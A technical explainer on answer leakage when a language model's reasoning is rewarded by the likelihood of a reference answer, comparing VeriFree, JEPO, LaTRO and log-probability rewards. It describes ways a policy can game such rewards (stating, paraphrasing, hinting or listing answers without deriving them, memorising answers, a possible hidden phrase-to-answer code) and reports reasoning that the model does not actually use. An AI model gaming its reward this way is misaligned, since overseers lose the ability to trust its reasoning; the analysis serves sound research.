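# Answer leakage in generated reasoning when the reward is the likelihood of a reference answer

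## How the reward works and what counts as a leaked answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text before it. Developers often train such models further by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In one family of methods, the policy writes some reasoning, and the reward is higher the more probable that reasoning makes a known correct answer. Answer leakage occurs when the reasoning raises the answer's probability by stating or hinting at the answer without deriving it.

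### Questions with an answer but no checker

Training reasoning by reinforcement learning usually requires a program that can mark answers. The policy writes its reasoning and a final answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if that answer matches the one in the dataset and 0 otherwise. This suits short mathematical answers, and a similar method suits code, where the program can run tests. Even matching numbers takes some care, because 8/5 and 1.6 are the same answer written differently (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, 2025). In law, chemistry or economics, a correct answer can take so many forms that rules for recognising it are hard to write. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a long mathematical proof, which can differ in every line from a good proof in the dataset and still be valid.

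A second language model can mark the answers instead, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this judge has to be strong, that the policy may learn to fool it, and that it takes up memory throughout training. A reference-likelihood reward needs no marking because the score doesn't depend on the policy's own final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), lists eleven reference-based methods, most of them built on some form of likelihood, alongside the ordinary correctness reward. It also notes that all these methods are limited because one stored answer may cover only part of the range of acceptable ones.

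### One training step

Let x be the question, z the reasoning that the policy writes, and y* the reference answer from the dataset. In the running example, x is "A train leaves at 14:35 and the journey takes 50 minutes. When does it arrive?" and y* is "15:25". The scorer is the model that computes p(y*|x,z), the probability of y* as the continuation of a text that contains x and then z.

1. The policy receives x and writes several reasonings, z₁, z₂ and so on. It samples its tokens at random, so the reasonings differ.
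2. The training program cuts each reasoning off before the final answer and attaches y*. In *GeneralThinker* (2026), for instance, the cut comes just before the command that puts a box around the final answer, and y* goes into the box in place of whatever the policy had written there.
3. The scorer processes the whole text in one pass and yields a probability for each token of y*, given everything before that token. Their product is p(y*|x,z). Nobody has to sample an answer at this point, which Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, count as a saving in computation.
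4. The program compares the scores within the group.
5. An update makes the tokens of the better reasonings more probable and those of the worse ones less so.

The comparison in step 4 matters because a raw score says little. An easy question gives high scores to every reasoning and a hard one gives low scores to all of them. A common remedy is to subtract from each reward the average of the others in its group:

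Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 rewards) / (G − 1)

Here G is the number of reasonings, Rᵢ is the reward of reasoning i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, the weight the update uses to make that reasoning more or less likely. Suppose four reasonings about the train score 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.10. The third has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.13 = +0.47, the second has −0.07, and the other two have −0.20 each. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Some methods also subtract the score that y* gets with no reasoning before it.

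Two rewards are basic, and most others are variants of them:

- the probability, R = p(y*|x,z)
- its logarithm, R = log p(y*|x,z), which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens

The probability of the reference answer and the logarithm of that probability rank any two reasonings for the same question in the same order but space them differently. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 0.009 to a probability reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 0.9. Both changes add the same amount to a logarithmic reward. Zhou and colleagues use the probability in their VeriFree method, and prove that it agrees on average with a correctness reward when only one string counts as correct. Kwiatkowski and colleagues argue for the logarithm, which ordinary pretraining also optimises.

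In both cases the reasoning enters the update through a single number. No part of the step examines whether z is an argument.

### Why a written answer becomes probable

Ordinary text repeats itself. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that, across more than 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. A model trained to predict such text will learn this pattern.

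Part of the mechanism is known. A language model draws on earlier tokens through components called attention heads, and some of these, called induction heads, copy them. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), if the current token A appeared earlier, followed by B, an induction head finds that B and makes B more likely to come next. If z contains "arrives at 15:25" and the answer slot opens with "arrives at", this copying alone makes "15:25" more likely.

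Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect on whole sentences in a 750-million-parameter model. They compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier copy of a sentence made over 90% of its tokens more probable, and further copies raised the probability almost steadily until it levelled off.

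A word that has already appeared can become more probable as the answer even without a matching lead-in. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a single random word, such as "Promotion", in front of an unrelated question about the colour of mangoes, and that word became more probable as the answer. Across their tests on GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, words that started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 could become 10 to 100 times more probable just by having appeared.

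*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives the closest measurement to the reward itself, using 26 models from seven families. It measures how much a sentence's average log-probability per token rises when the prompt contains that sentence. Apart from the averaging over length, this is how much a log-probability reward rises when y* is added to the context. On factual questions the gain averaged 2.02 over six models, which in natural logarithms multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 7.5. The sentence was never the right answer, so correctness cannot explain the gain. Instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) left the gain nearly unchanged. Larger size reduced it only slightly, from 3.91 on opinion questions in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in one about fifty times larger.

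The answer's position in z probably matters too. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters copied random sequences less well as the distance to the original grew. Random tokens are harder to copy than sentences, but the result suggests that an answer is easiest to copy when it is in the last line of z, right next to y*.

The evidence so far concerns answers repeated in the same words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second set of heads that copy meanings. Disabling those heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms but left the copying of nonsense tokens intact. Disabling 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B instead made the model paraphrase a passage rather than repeat it word for word. The meaning-copying heads therefore give a paraphrased answer a way to raise the probability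 of y* too, though these experiments used word lists and short passages and did not measure the size of the effect for a long reference answer.

### The kinds of leak

Four kinds of text can raise the probability of "15:25" without working out the arrival time.

| Kind | What the reasoning contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim leak | the answer in the reference's own words | "The answer is 15:25." |
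| Paraphrased leak | the answer in other words | "It gets in at twenty-five past three in the afternoon." |
| Hint | text that narrows the answer down without giving it | "The arrival is a little before half past three." |
| Candidate list | several possible answers, with no choice among them | "It could be 15:15, 15:25 or 15:35." |

A search for the string "15:25" finds the verbatim leak and the candidate list but misses the paraphrase and the hint. The candidate list works by dividing the scorer's probability among three times. If the split is even, y* gets about a third, which is a large improvement if its probability was one in a hundred before.

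These kinds of leakage are not sharply defined. For example, "Twenty-five minutes already take the train to 15:00, so it arrives after three" narrows down the answer but is also a correct first step. Reasoning that weighs three arrival times counts as a candidate list here only if it never settles on one; otherwise it is ordinary deliberation.

### Why the answer's presence proves little

The proper derivation "Twenty-five minutes take the train to 15:00, and the other 25 take it to 15:25" contains the reference answer word for word, just as the verbatim leak does. Sound reasoning normally ends by stating its conclusion, so finding the reference answer y* in the reasoning z does not show that the answer leaked.

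Reasoning models state their answers repeatedly, so repetition is a poor sign of leakage. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 9,000 reasoning traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84% to 89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it did so about five to nine times on average before stopping. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating written explanations, describes leaked labels as tending to be repetitive and tautological. By that description, a good deal of reasoning that leaks nothing would look suspect.

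Text that follows a candidate answer usually does little to change it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight models on five mathematical benchmarks and found that over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next only confirmed the answer the model already had. For a separate training set, they cut reasonings off right after a candidate answer and had the model finish. The final answer differed from the candidate in under 0.5% of cases. They had selected reasonings that were all correct and all repeated the right answer more than six times, so the figure covers only cases where the model had settled on an answer. Even in those cases, it doesn't show whether the derivation or the stated candidate produced the final answer, since both come before it and either might have.

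This difficulty predates these rewards. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied whether a written explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. They counted an explanation as leaking if a second model could predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. Their definition is broader than the one used here, which doesn't count a derivation as a leak just because it states its result. Human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another, and the researchers wrote that "we do not think label leakage means an explanation is bad". To account for leakage, they measured the explanation's benefit separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and averaged the two results. But when they went on to optimise explanations for the observer's success, they added a penalty to discourage what they called the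 trivial solution, in which the explanation only restates the output.

A reference-likelihood reward has no such built-in penalty. The derivation and the bare statement can both bring p(y*|x,z) close to 1, and small differences in wording may then decide which scores higher. A derivation that ends in "3.25 p.m." can score lower than a bare "15:25", because the reward is the likelihood of y* exactly as written. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, magnifies such differences. The highest-scoring reasoning in a group with scores of 0.95, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97 has an advantage of about 1.4, compared with about 1.7 in the earlier group, where the best score was 0.60 and the next 0.20.

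### Three questions for every method

In each method, the form a leak can take depends on whether the policy sees y*, whether the scorer sees x, and whether the scorer and the policy are the same model.

If the policy's prompt contains only the question, its reasoning is answer-blind. The policy can still write "15:25" without showing any working, but it must have recalled, guessed or silently computed the time, and a wrong guess will usually make y* less probable. If the prompt also contains y*, the reasoning is answer-conditioned, and the policy can copy the answer on every question, including those it could never have solved.

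A scorer that is given x can work out part of the answer from the question. With the departure time and the length of the journey, it may assign a high likelihood to "15:25" from only the hint about half past three, or with no reasoning at all. Without x, the scorer has to rely on z, and the hint helps much less because many times are a little before half past three. A verbatim leak remains just as effective, because the scorer can copy the answer from z without the question.

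When the policy scores its own reasoning, each update also changes the scorer. Many of these methods also train the model directly to produce y* after z, which strengthens any link that has formed between them. In principle, the model could learn to treat a phrase as a signal for a particular answer even if the phrase means nothing to a reader. A frozen scorer can't learn such a code during training, but its existing biases, including its tendency to copy, stay fixed, and the policy can learn to exploit them over the course of training.

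## VeriFree, where the policy never sees the answer

VeriFree, which Zhou and colleagues released in May 2025, is about the simplest way to use a reference-likelihood reward. The policy generates its reasoning z from a prompt that contains the question x and a formatting instruction, but not the reference answer y*. The policy is also the scorer. When scoring, it receives x, z and y*, and the reward is the plain probability p(y*|x,z).

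### From a correctness reward to a likelihood

Suppose that exactly one string counts as correct. After a given reasoning z, the policy produces that string with probability p(y*|x,z), so its average correctness reward over many sampled answers is

1 × p(y*|x,z) + 0 × (1 − p(y*|x,z)) = p(y*|x,z)

This is the VeriFree reward. Averaging over the reasonings as well gives the policy's expected accuracy on the question:

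J = E_z[p(y*|x,z)]

Both rewards therefore have the same objective, and VeriFree only removes the randomness of sampling one answer. If a piece of reasoning leaves the policy with a 0.4 chance of answering "15:25", the correctness reward is 1 for 40% of sampled answers and 0 for the rest, while VeriFree's reward is always 0.4. Zhou and colleagues prove that their estimate of the gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) never has a higher variance than the usual one. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* contains the same estimate and a similar proof.

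The gradient has two parts because J depends on the parameters in two places: the probability of writing z and the probability of y* after z. The product rule gives

∇J = E_z[p(y*|x,z) · ∇log p(z|x) + p(y*|x,z) · ∇log p(y*|x,z)]

The first part, the reasoning term, makes a reasoning trace more likely in proportion to its score. The second, the answer term, is ordinary supervised training on the reference answer, weighted by the score. Zhou and colleagues sample eight traces per question and subtract from each trace's score the average of the other seven, but only in the reasoning term. That term can therefore make a trace less likely as well as more likely, whereas the answer term always makes y* more likely. Without the subtraction, the final accuracy of their smallest model was more than 3% lower.

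### Where the reasoning ends

The prompt asks the policy to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box between two answer tags. The program ends z one character before the end of the opening tag, because the tag's last character can merge with the text after it into different tokens, depending on whether that text is the policy's own answer or y*. A variant that ended z after the complete tag trained less stably.

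The cut removes only the boxed answer. If the policy states its answer earlier in its reasoning, that statement stays in z and the scorer can copy it. This happens in both of the training examples that Zhou and colleagues print. One question asks which hazard class a black-and-white skull-and-crossbones placard indicates. The reasoning gives the answer, "Class 6", in its first sentence and then describes the two divisions of that class. The other asks which type of object astronomers measure distances to using the period-luminosity relation. The reasoning names Cepheid variables (a kind of pulsating star) in its first sentence, explains the method at length, and names them again immediately before the cut. Both questions mainly test recall, so there was little to derive.

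### Results

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 61,000 questions from the web, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with a verifier, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks whether the policy's final answer matches the reference. The table shows percent accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Before training | With verifier | VeriFree |
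|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 1.7 billion | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 4 billion | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 billion | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 1.7 billion | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| SuperGPQA | 4 billion | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| SuperGPQA | 8 billion | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GPQA | 1.7 billion | 17.7 | 36.4 | 30.3 |
| GPQA | 4 billion | 24.7 | 44.4 | 42.4 |
| GPQA | 8 billion | 38.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

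The two methods score similarly on the two larger benchmarks, but the verifier-trained model is clearly ahead on GPQA at the smallest size. The mathematics results are more uneven. At 8 billion parameters, VeriFree scored 25.2 against 17.8 on AIME24, a competition test, but its 30.5 on Minerva Math was below both the untrained model's 38.2 and the verifier-trained model's 39.0. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reward, because training also penalized the verifier-trained model for bad formatting and for answers of the wrong length.

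VeriFree did less well in tests by the developers of RLPR, a competing method. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reprints their results for Qwen2.5-7B. VeriFree raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 49.4, while training with a rule-based checker reached 52.6 and with a verifier model 52.0.

These benchmarks grade the answer that the policy generates by itself, without y*, so the gains show that it learned more than how to raise its own score. The average response on MMLU-Pro also grew longer at all three model sizes, from 613 to 776 tokens in the largest, so the policy didn't drift towards one-line answers. Neither the gains nor the longer responses show whether the extra text helped to produce the answer.

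### Why a blind policy cannot copy

Zhou and colleagues do not discuss answer leakage or copying in their paper. They mention "reward hacking", where a policy earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, but only as a weakness of verifier models. The main text of the ICLR 2026 version doesn't discuss leakage either. The following argument is an inference from VeriFree's design.

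1. The policy writes every token of z using only the question and its own parameters.
2. The program attaches y* once z is complete, so y* cannot influence anything in z.
3. Any answer stated in z is therefore the policy's own prediction, and it may be wrong.
4. The scorer copies a wrong answer as readily as a right one, which takes probability away from y*.
5. Stating an answer without working it out therefore pays only as often as the answer is right.

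Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that the policy skips the working in the train problem and simply states an arrival time, which is right with probability 0.4. Suppose also that the scorer gives a stated answer a probability of 0.98, and gives the reference answer 0.01 when the reasoning has stated a different time. The expected reward is

0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.398

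or about 0.40. The expected accuracy is also 0.398, because the scorer and the policy are the same model. The 0.98 and the 0.01 are the probabilities with which the policy itself would go on to answer "15:25".

A policy that could read y* would earn 0.98 on every question by copying it. Without seeing y*, the policy can earn more only by being right more often. If working out the time raised its success rate from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected reward would rise to about 0.69, and training would favour the working. But if the working did not change the success rate, the expected reward would be the same with or without it.

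Giving hints doesn't avoid this problem, because a policy that can't see the answer also has to guess which hint to give. Writing "a little before half past three" lowers the score if the train arrives at noon. The policy can hedge by listing several candidate answers, but whether that raises the score depends on whether the reward uses probability or log-probability, which the next section discusses.

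### Where the argument weakens

The argument depends on two assumptions that can fail: y* can reach the policy only through its prompt during the current step, and only one string is correct.

**Hints in the question.** A question can reveal part of its answer. Multiple-choice options include y* among a few alternatives, and a blind guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, which gives an expected reward of about 0.50 with the numbers above. A badly scraped web page might even leave the answer in the question. Zhou and colleagues used a larger model to remove low-quality items, but they don't report how many questions gave their answers away. They also didn't measure the effect of such hints, so this limit is inferred from reasoning.

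**Contaminated pretraining data.** The policy may have read the question together with its answer during pretraining, in which case it can recall y* without seeing it in the prompt. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen3, the model family that VeriFree trains, only the beginning of benchmark questions, checked whether it could complete and answer them, and found "pronounced evidence of data contamination". *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines how reinforcement learning activates such memorised shortcuts. The Qwen3 test used benchmark questions rather than VeriFree's training questions. The training questions also come from the web, so some recall is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the reward came from it. Contamination is less of a problem for the comparison with the verifier than for the gains over the untrained model, because both methods started from the same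 models.

**Repeated passes over the data can let the policy memorize answers.** The policy does not see y* within one step, but the update at the end of the step carries information about y* into its parameters. Suppose four reasonings state four different arrival times and only one is right. With the scores above, the right one gets an advantage of +0.97 and each of the others −0.32, so the reasoning term trains the policy to state "15:25" for this question. The answer term trains "15:25" directly. If the question returns later, the policy may produce the memorized answer, and its success rate can rise from 0.4 towards 1 without its reasoning improving. A correctness reward has the same weakness.

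The policy had little opportunity to memorise training answers in the published runs. The two smaller models trained for about 4,000 steps at 16 questions per step, which is about 64,000 questions, or roughly one pass over the data. The largest model saw less than one pass. This estimate is based on the reported settings and doesn't account for near-duplicate questions. Zhou and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on data without any mathematics, and its scores on mathematics benchmarks still rose. Memorised training answers can't explain that improvement, although contamination of the benchmarks might explain part of it.

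The equality with accuracy holds only if only one string counts as correct. Otherwise, a lucky guess of "8/5", in the dataset's format, can earn a higher reward than a sound derivation that ends in "1.6". The Cepheid example shows a mild form of this problem, since the stored answer was "cepheid variable stars" and the policy wrote "Cepheid variables".

Zhou and colleagues built a version of a mathematics dataset with several equivalent answers for each question and trained their smallest model on it. Accuracy was slightly better than with one answer per question. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* reports a larger separation between accuracy and likelihood. Training 70-billion-parameter models with a checker that recognises equivalent expressions raised their test accuracy but not the likelihood of the particular answers stored in the dataset. Neither experiment measured leakage. The wording problem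 could lead the policy to write its answer in several forms, such as "8/5, that is, 1.6", which would raise the score without adding any reasoning.

**Long reasoning.** Training also needs right and wrong reasoning to receive different scores. Kao and colleagues measured the probability of the reference answer on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond and found that, as reasoning grew longer, the scores for correct and incorrect final answers became more similar. Scores also varied less within each group of samples. This doesn't let the policy copy the answer, and the reward still equals expected accuracy when only one string is correct. But the update depends on score differences within the group, so training gets a weaker signal for distinguishing good reasoning from bad.

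Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that VeriFree learns nothing from a question if the reference answer starts with a probability of almost zero, because that probability multiplies both parts of the gradient. This multiplication also makes it hard for the answer term to force an improbable y* into the parameters, which is the main difference between VeriFree and two earlier methods.

### The "7 apples" objection to JEPO and LaTRO

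JEPO (from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*) and LaTRO (from *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, 2024) also have the policy write its reasoning without seeing the answer. Both treat the reasoning as a hidden variable between the question and the answer, and train the model to produce y* after z. According to Zhou and colleagues, the methods differ in how they weight the two parts of the gradient.

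| Method | Weight on the reasoning z | Weight on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 1 if the sampled answer is right, otherwise 0 | the same |
| VeriFree | p(y*\|x,z) | p(y*\|x,z) |
| JEPO | log p(y*\|x,z) | 1 |
| LaTRO | log p(y*\|x,z), minus a penalty for drifting from the original model | 1 |

The objection concerns the last column. If the reasoning ends "finally resulting in a total of 7 apples" but the correct answer is 6, JEPO and LaTRO still train the model, with a weight of 1, to answer "6" immediately after that text. VeriFree uses a weight of p(y*|x,z), which might be 0.01 here. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the full weight could promote poor reasoning by reinforcing a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer.

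If they are right, the failure is almost the reverse of answer leakage. The model would learn to produce y* from the question regardless of the reasoning. Because the same model computes the scores, they would also depend less on the quality of z.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* gives some support for this. Its answer term has an adjustable weight, and on short mathematical answers small values, from 0 to 0.01, tended to work best. The paper's explanation, which is speculative, is that a large weight leads the model to memorise the reference answer whatever the context, and so to overfit the training set. On long proofs, by contrast, a weight of about 1 was important, and without the answer term the likelihood of unseen proofs levelled off at a lower value. The paper suggests that the reasoning for a proof is usually only an outline, so the model still has to learn to write the proof itself.

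These results also weaken the objection to JEPO in practice. For short answers like "6", JEPO works best with a weight of at most 0.01, whereas the comparison above assumes 1. The better-performing version of JEPO also takes the logarithm of the average probability over several reasonings. Its gradient divides a total weight of 1 among the reasonings in proportion to their scores. If one of four reasonings scores 0.98 and the other three conclude "7 apples" and score 0.01 each, the sound one receives about 97% of the weight. The objection still applies when all four conclude 7, because each then receives a quarter of the weight, about a hundred times what it would receive under VeriFree.

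Zhou and colleagues add that JEPO and LaTRO consistently do worse than training with a verifier, and cite the JEPO paper for this. But that paper, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, reports that the multi-sample version of JEPO roughly matched a correctness reward on held-out mathematics questions with an 8-billion-parameter model and did modestly better with a 70-billion-parameter one. The apples example is a good reason to keep the answer term small when answers are short, but it doesn't show that JEPO trains worse reasoning.

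### Is a correct guess a solution?

If a policy that cannot see the reference answer writes only "The answer is 15:25", it has produced a verbatim leak, even though it received no information from the dataset during that step. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the training.

On one view, the correct guess is a solution. The policy found the answer with its own parameters, perhaps through a computation it didn't write down, and would have found it in a test as well. For a recall question such as the one about the hazard placard, it is hard to say what else the reasoning should contain. Any objection to rewarding such guesses also applies to the ordinary correctness reward, which gives them the same reward on average.

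On the other view, the policy has earned a reward for reasoning it did not do. The update makes all of z more likely, including text that played no part in finding the answer. This matters if people read the reasoning to check the answer or to learn how the model reached it.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested how often a correctness reward leads to reasoning the model actually uses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem and scored its reasoning in two ways.

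- For causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A score near zero means that the answer was settled before the reasoning began.
- For sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a stronger model, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

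Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, direct answering worked about as well, with accuracy averaging 5 percentage points higher than with reasoning. On the other tasks, accuracy was 18 points higher with reasoning. In the extreme case, a Llama model of similar size trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki wrote only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, which it had copied from the prompt's formatting example.

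On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, however, both scores rose, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. On the 40 tasks, both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This fits the train example, in which training favours the working only if the working makes the policy more accurate.

The study supports the second view, but its support is only indirect for VeriFree. Yu and colleagues used correctness rewards and did not measure VeriFree's reasoning, so their result carries over only because the two objectives are equal. VeriFree's training questions also differ a good deal from algorithmic puzzles. The growth in response length is mildly encouraging, because longer reasoning correlated with higher causal importance (0.7) in Yu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model.

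A high causal importance score also doesn't show that the policy derived its answer. Suppose a policy writes several lines of general remarks and states "15:25" only at the end. If its probability of answering "15:25" is 0.4 at every earlier cut and 0.98 after the statement, the causal importance score is about 0.23 in natural logarithms, well above the 0.15 that marked a low score. The model's answer depends on the statement, but the statement is still a guess. The sufficiency score is less vulnerable to this problem because it is computed after removing exact matches of the answer, although a paraphrased answer would remain.

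Yu and colleagues also added each score to the correctness reward in turn. Training on either score generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Policies with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how much their reasoning contributes, and a reward equal to expected accuracy does not distinguish between them.

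## Probability against log-probability, and when listing several answers pays

A policy that can't see the reference answer can't copy it, but it can still choose whether to commit to one guess or list several. VeriFree's reward is the probability of the reference answer, which equals the policy's expected accuracy, so it favours committing to one guess. The logarithm of that probability doesn't equal expected accuracy, and under it a list of guesses can score higher than the best single guess. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the two rewards in February 2026.

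### What the comparison covered

The policies were two instruction-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. In every reinforcement learning run the policy wrote its reasoning from the question alone, and for the likelihood rewards it also served as the scorer, as in VeriFree. The runs differed in the reward:

- the probability p(y*|x,z), as in VeriFree
- its logarithm
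- JEPO's reward, the logarithm of the average probability over a group of reasonings
- per-token averages of the probability and of the log-probability
- an ordinary correctness reward, based on an exact match with y*

A further baseline, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to produce y* straight after the question with no reasoning at all.

Two of the datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short answers that a program can check. The other two, Alpaca and NuminaProof, have long answers and about 50,000 training examples each. Alpaca pairs general instructions with written responses, and NuminaProof pairs theorems with proofs. For the long-answer datasets, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how probable held-out reference answers were under the trained model.

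### Why the logarithm rewards a list

Suppose the policy gives "15:25" a probability of 0.5 of being the train's arrival time, "15:15" 0.3 and "15:35" 0.2. Suppose also that these probabilities are calibrated, so that over many such questions, answers given a probability of 0.5 are right half the time, and likewise for the others. If the reasoning gives only one time, the scorer assigns that time a probability of 0.98 and each of the others 0.01. If the reasoning lists all three, the scorer assigns each one third.

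| Reasoning | Expected probability | Expected log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to "15:25" | 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.495 | 0.5 × ln 0.98 + 0.5 × ln 0.01 = −2.31 |
| Lists all three times | 1/3 = 0.333 | ln(1/3) = −1.10 |

When the policy's favourite answer has an even chance of being correct, committing to it earns more on average than listing several answers under the probability reward, but less under log-probability, which penalises a wrong commitment much more heavily. Compared with the list, a correct commitment gains 0.65 in probability and a wrong one loses 0.32. In log-probability, a correct commitment gains 1.08 and a wrong one loses 3.51. With these numbers, the policy must be more than about 76% sure of its favourite for committing to beat the list under log-probability, compared with just over one third under the probability reward.

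Committing to one time has a lower expected log-probability when the scorer copies the stated time more confidently. If the scorer gives each unstated time a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the expected log-probability falls to −4.61, while the expected probability barely changes, to 0.50.

The expected log-probability is highest when the scorer's probabilities match the beliefs, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives −1.03, better than an even list. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), on training models to report their confidence, gives the logarithmic score as the most familiar example. The plain probability isn't a proper scoring rule, because the expected probability of the correct option is highest when all the probability is on a single option, as *SanSi* (2026) points out in its work on training a model to choose among fixed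 options.

A sound derivation scores higher than a list under both rewards. If working out the time makes the policy certain of the right answer, the reward is 0.98, or −0.02 in logarithms, which is higher than both rows of the table. But under the logarithm, a policy that already lists answers gains less from working out the time, because the score improves by 1.08 over the list, compared with 2.29 over a bare guess.

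### JEPO scores the group together

JEPO's multi-sample reward lets the policy hedge without putting several answers into one piece of reasoning. For G reasonings on the same question it is

R = log[(1/G) · (p(y*|x,z₁) + … + p(y*|x,z_G))]

Because the averaging happens before the logarithm, one good reasoning can rescue the group. Each reasoning's advantage is the group's reward minus the reward that the other G − 1 would have earned without it. Take four reasonings that commit to four different times, with "15:25" among them. The correct one scores 0.98 and the others 0.01. Under JEPO the correct one has an advantage of +3.23 and each wrong one −0.28. If every reasoning instead earned its own log-probability, the advantages would be +4.58 and −1.53, so a wrong commitment would cost far more relative to a right one. (JEPO then rescales and clips these values before the update.)

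If the policy has the same beliefs as before and commits to one time in each reasoning, chosen at random according to those beliefs, its expected reward is −2.86 with one reasoning, −1.56 with four, and approaches −1.03 as the group grows. With four, an even list inside every reasoning would still do better, at −1.10, but by much less than with one. With an unlimited group, the policy would gain nothing from lists, and the reward would be the log of its overall chance of producing y*. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the average success rate, and maximum likelihood, which maximises the average of its logarithm.

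### Short answers: the same best guess, held less firmly

Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Accuracy under sampling therefore also depends on how much probability the model leaves on other answers. The table shows percent correct after training with 32 reasonings per question.

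| Model and dataset | Log-probability, greedy | Log-probability, sampled | Probability, greedy | Probability, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 43.3 | 34.7 | 44.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen, MATH | 56.8 | 44.2 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 32.4 | 18.0 | 31.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 37.9 | 25.8 | 38.7 | 36.8 |

Models trained with the two rewards are about equally accurate with greedy decoding, but the log-probability models are much less accurate with sampling. They lose a larger share of their accuracy on DeepScaleR, where both models are right less often. These are averages over only two runs each, but the sampling gap is much larger than the differences between runs.

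The invented beliefs about the train produce the same pattern. A policy that spreads its probability in proportion to its beliefs still gives "15:25" the most, so it is right half the time with greedy decoding but only 38% of the time with sampling. A policy that commits to "15:25" is right about 50% of the time with either method. Spreading probability evenly over the answers would have hurt greedy accuracy too, because the best guess would be no more probable than the others. So the results look more like a weighted spread than an even one.

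Kwiatkowski and colleagues interpret the results similarly. They note that training on the probability makes little distinction between giving a wrong answer 0.99 and giving it 1. Models trained on the logarithm leave some probability on every plausible answer, so when they are wrong "they are not *confidently* wrong". Perplexity on the reference answers supports this. For Llama on MATH, it was 2.2 after log-probability training, 7.1 after probability training and 2.6 after supervised fine-tuning without reasoning.

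### Nobody has counted the lists

Probability can be spread over several answers after the reasoning even if the reasoning lists no candidates. The reasoning might stop before it reaches an answer, or it might state "15:25" as firmly as ever while the scorer learns to give stated answers less probability. The second is quite plausible here, because log-probability training gives the answer term its full weight and so, as in the "7 apples" example, trains the model towards y* even when the reasoning ends in a different answer. A scorer that gives "15:25" a probability of only 0.5 after the reasoning has stated it would get the full −1.03 without any list.

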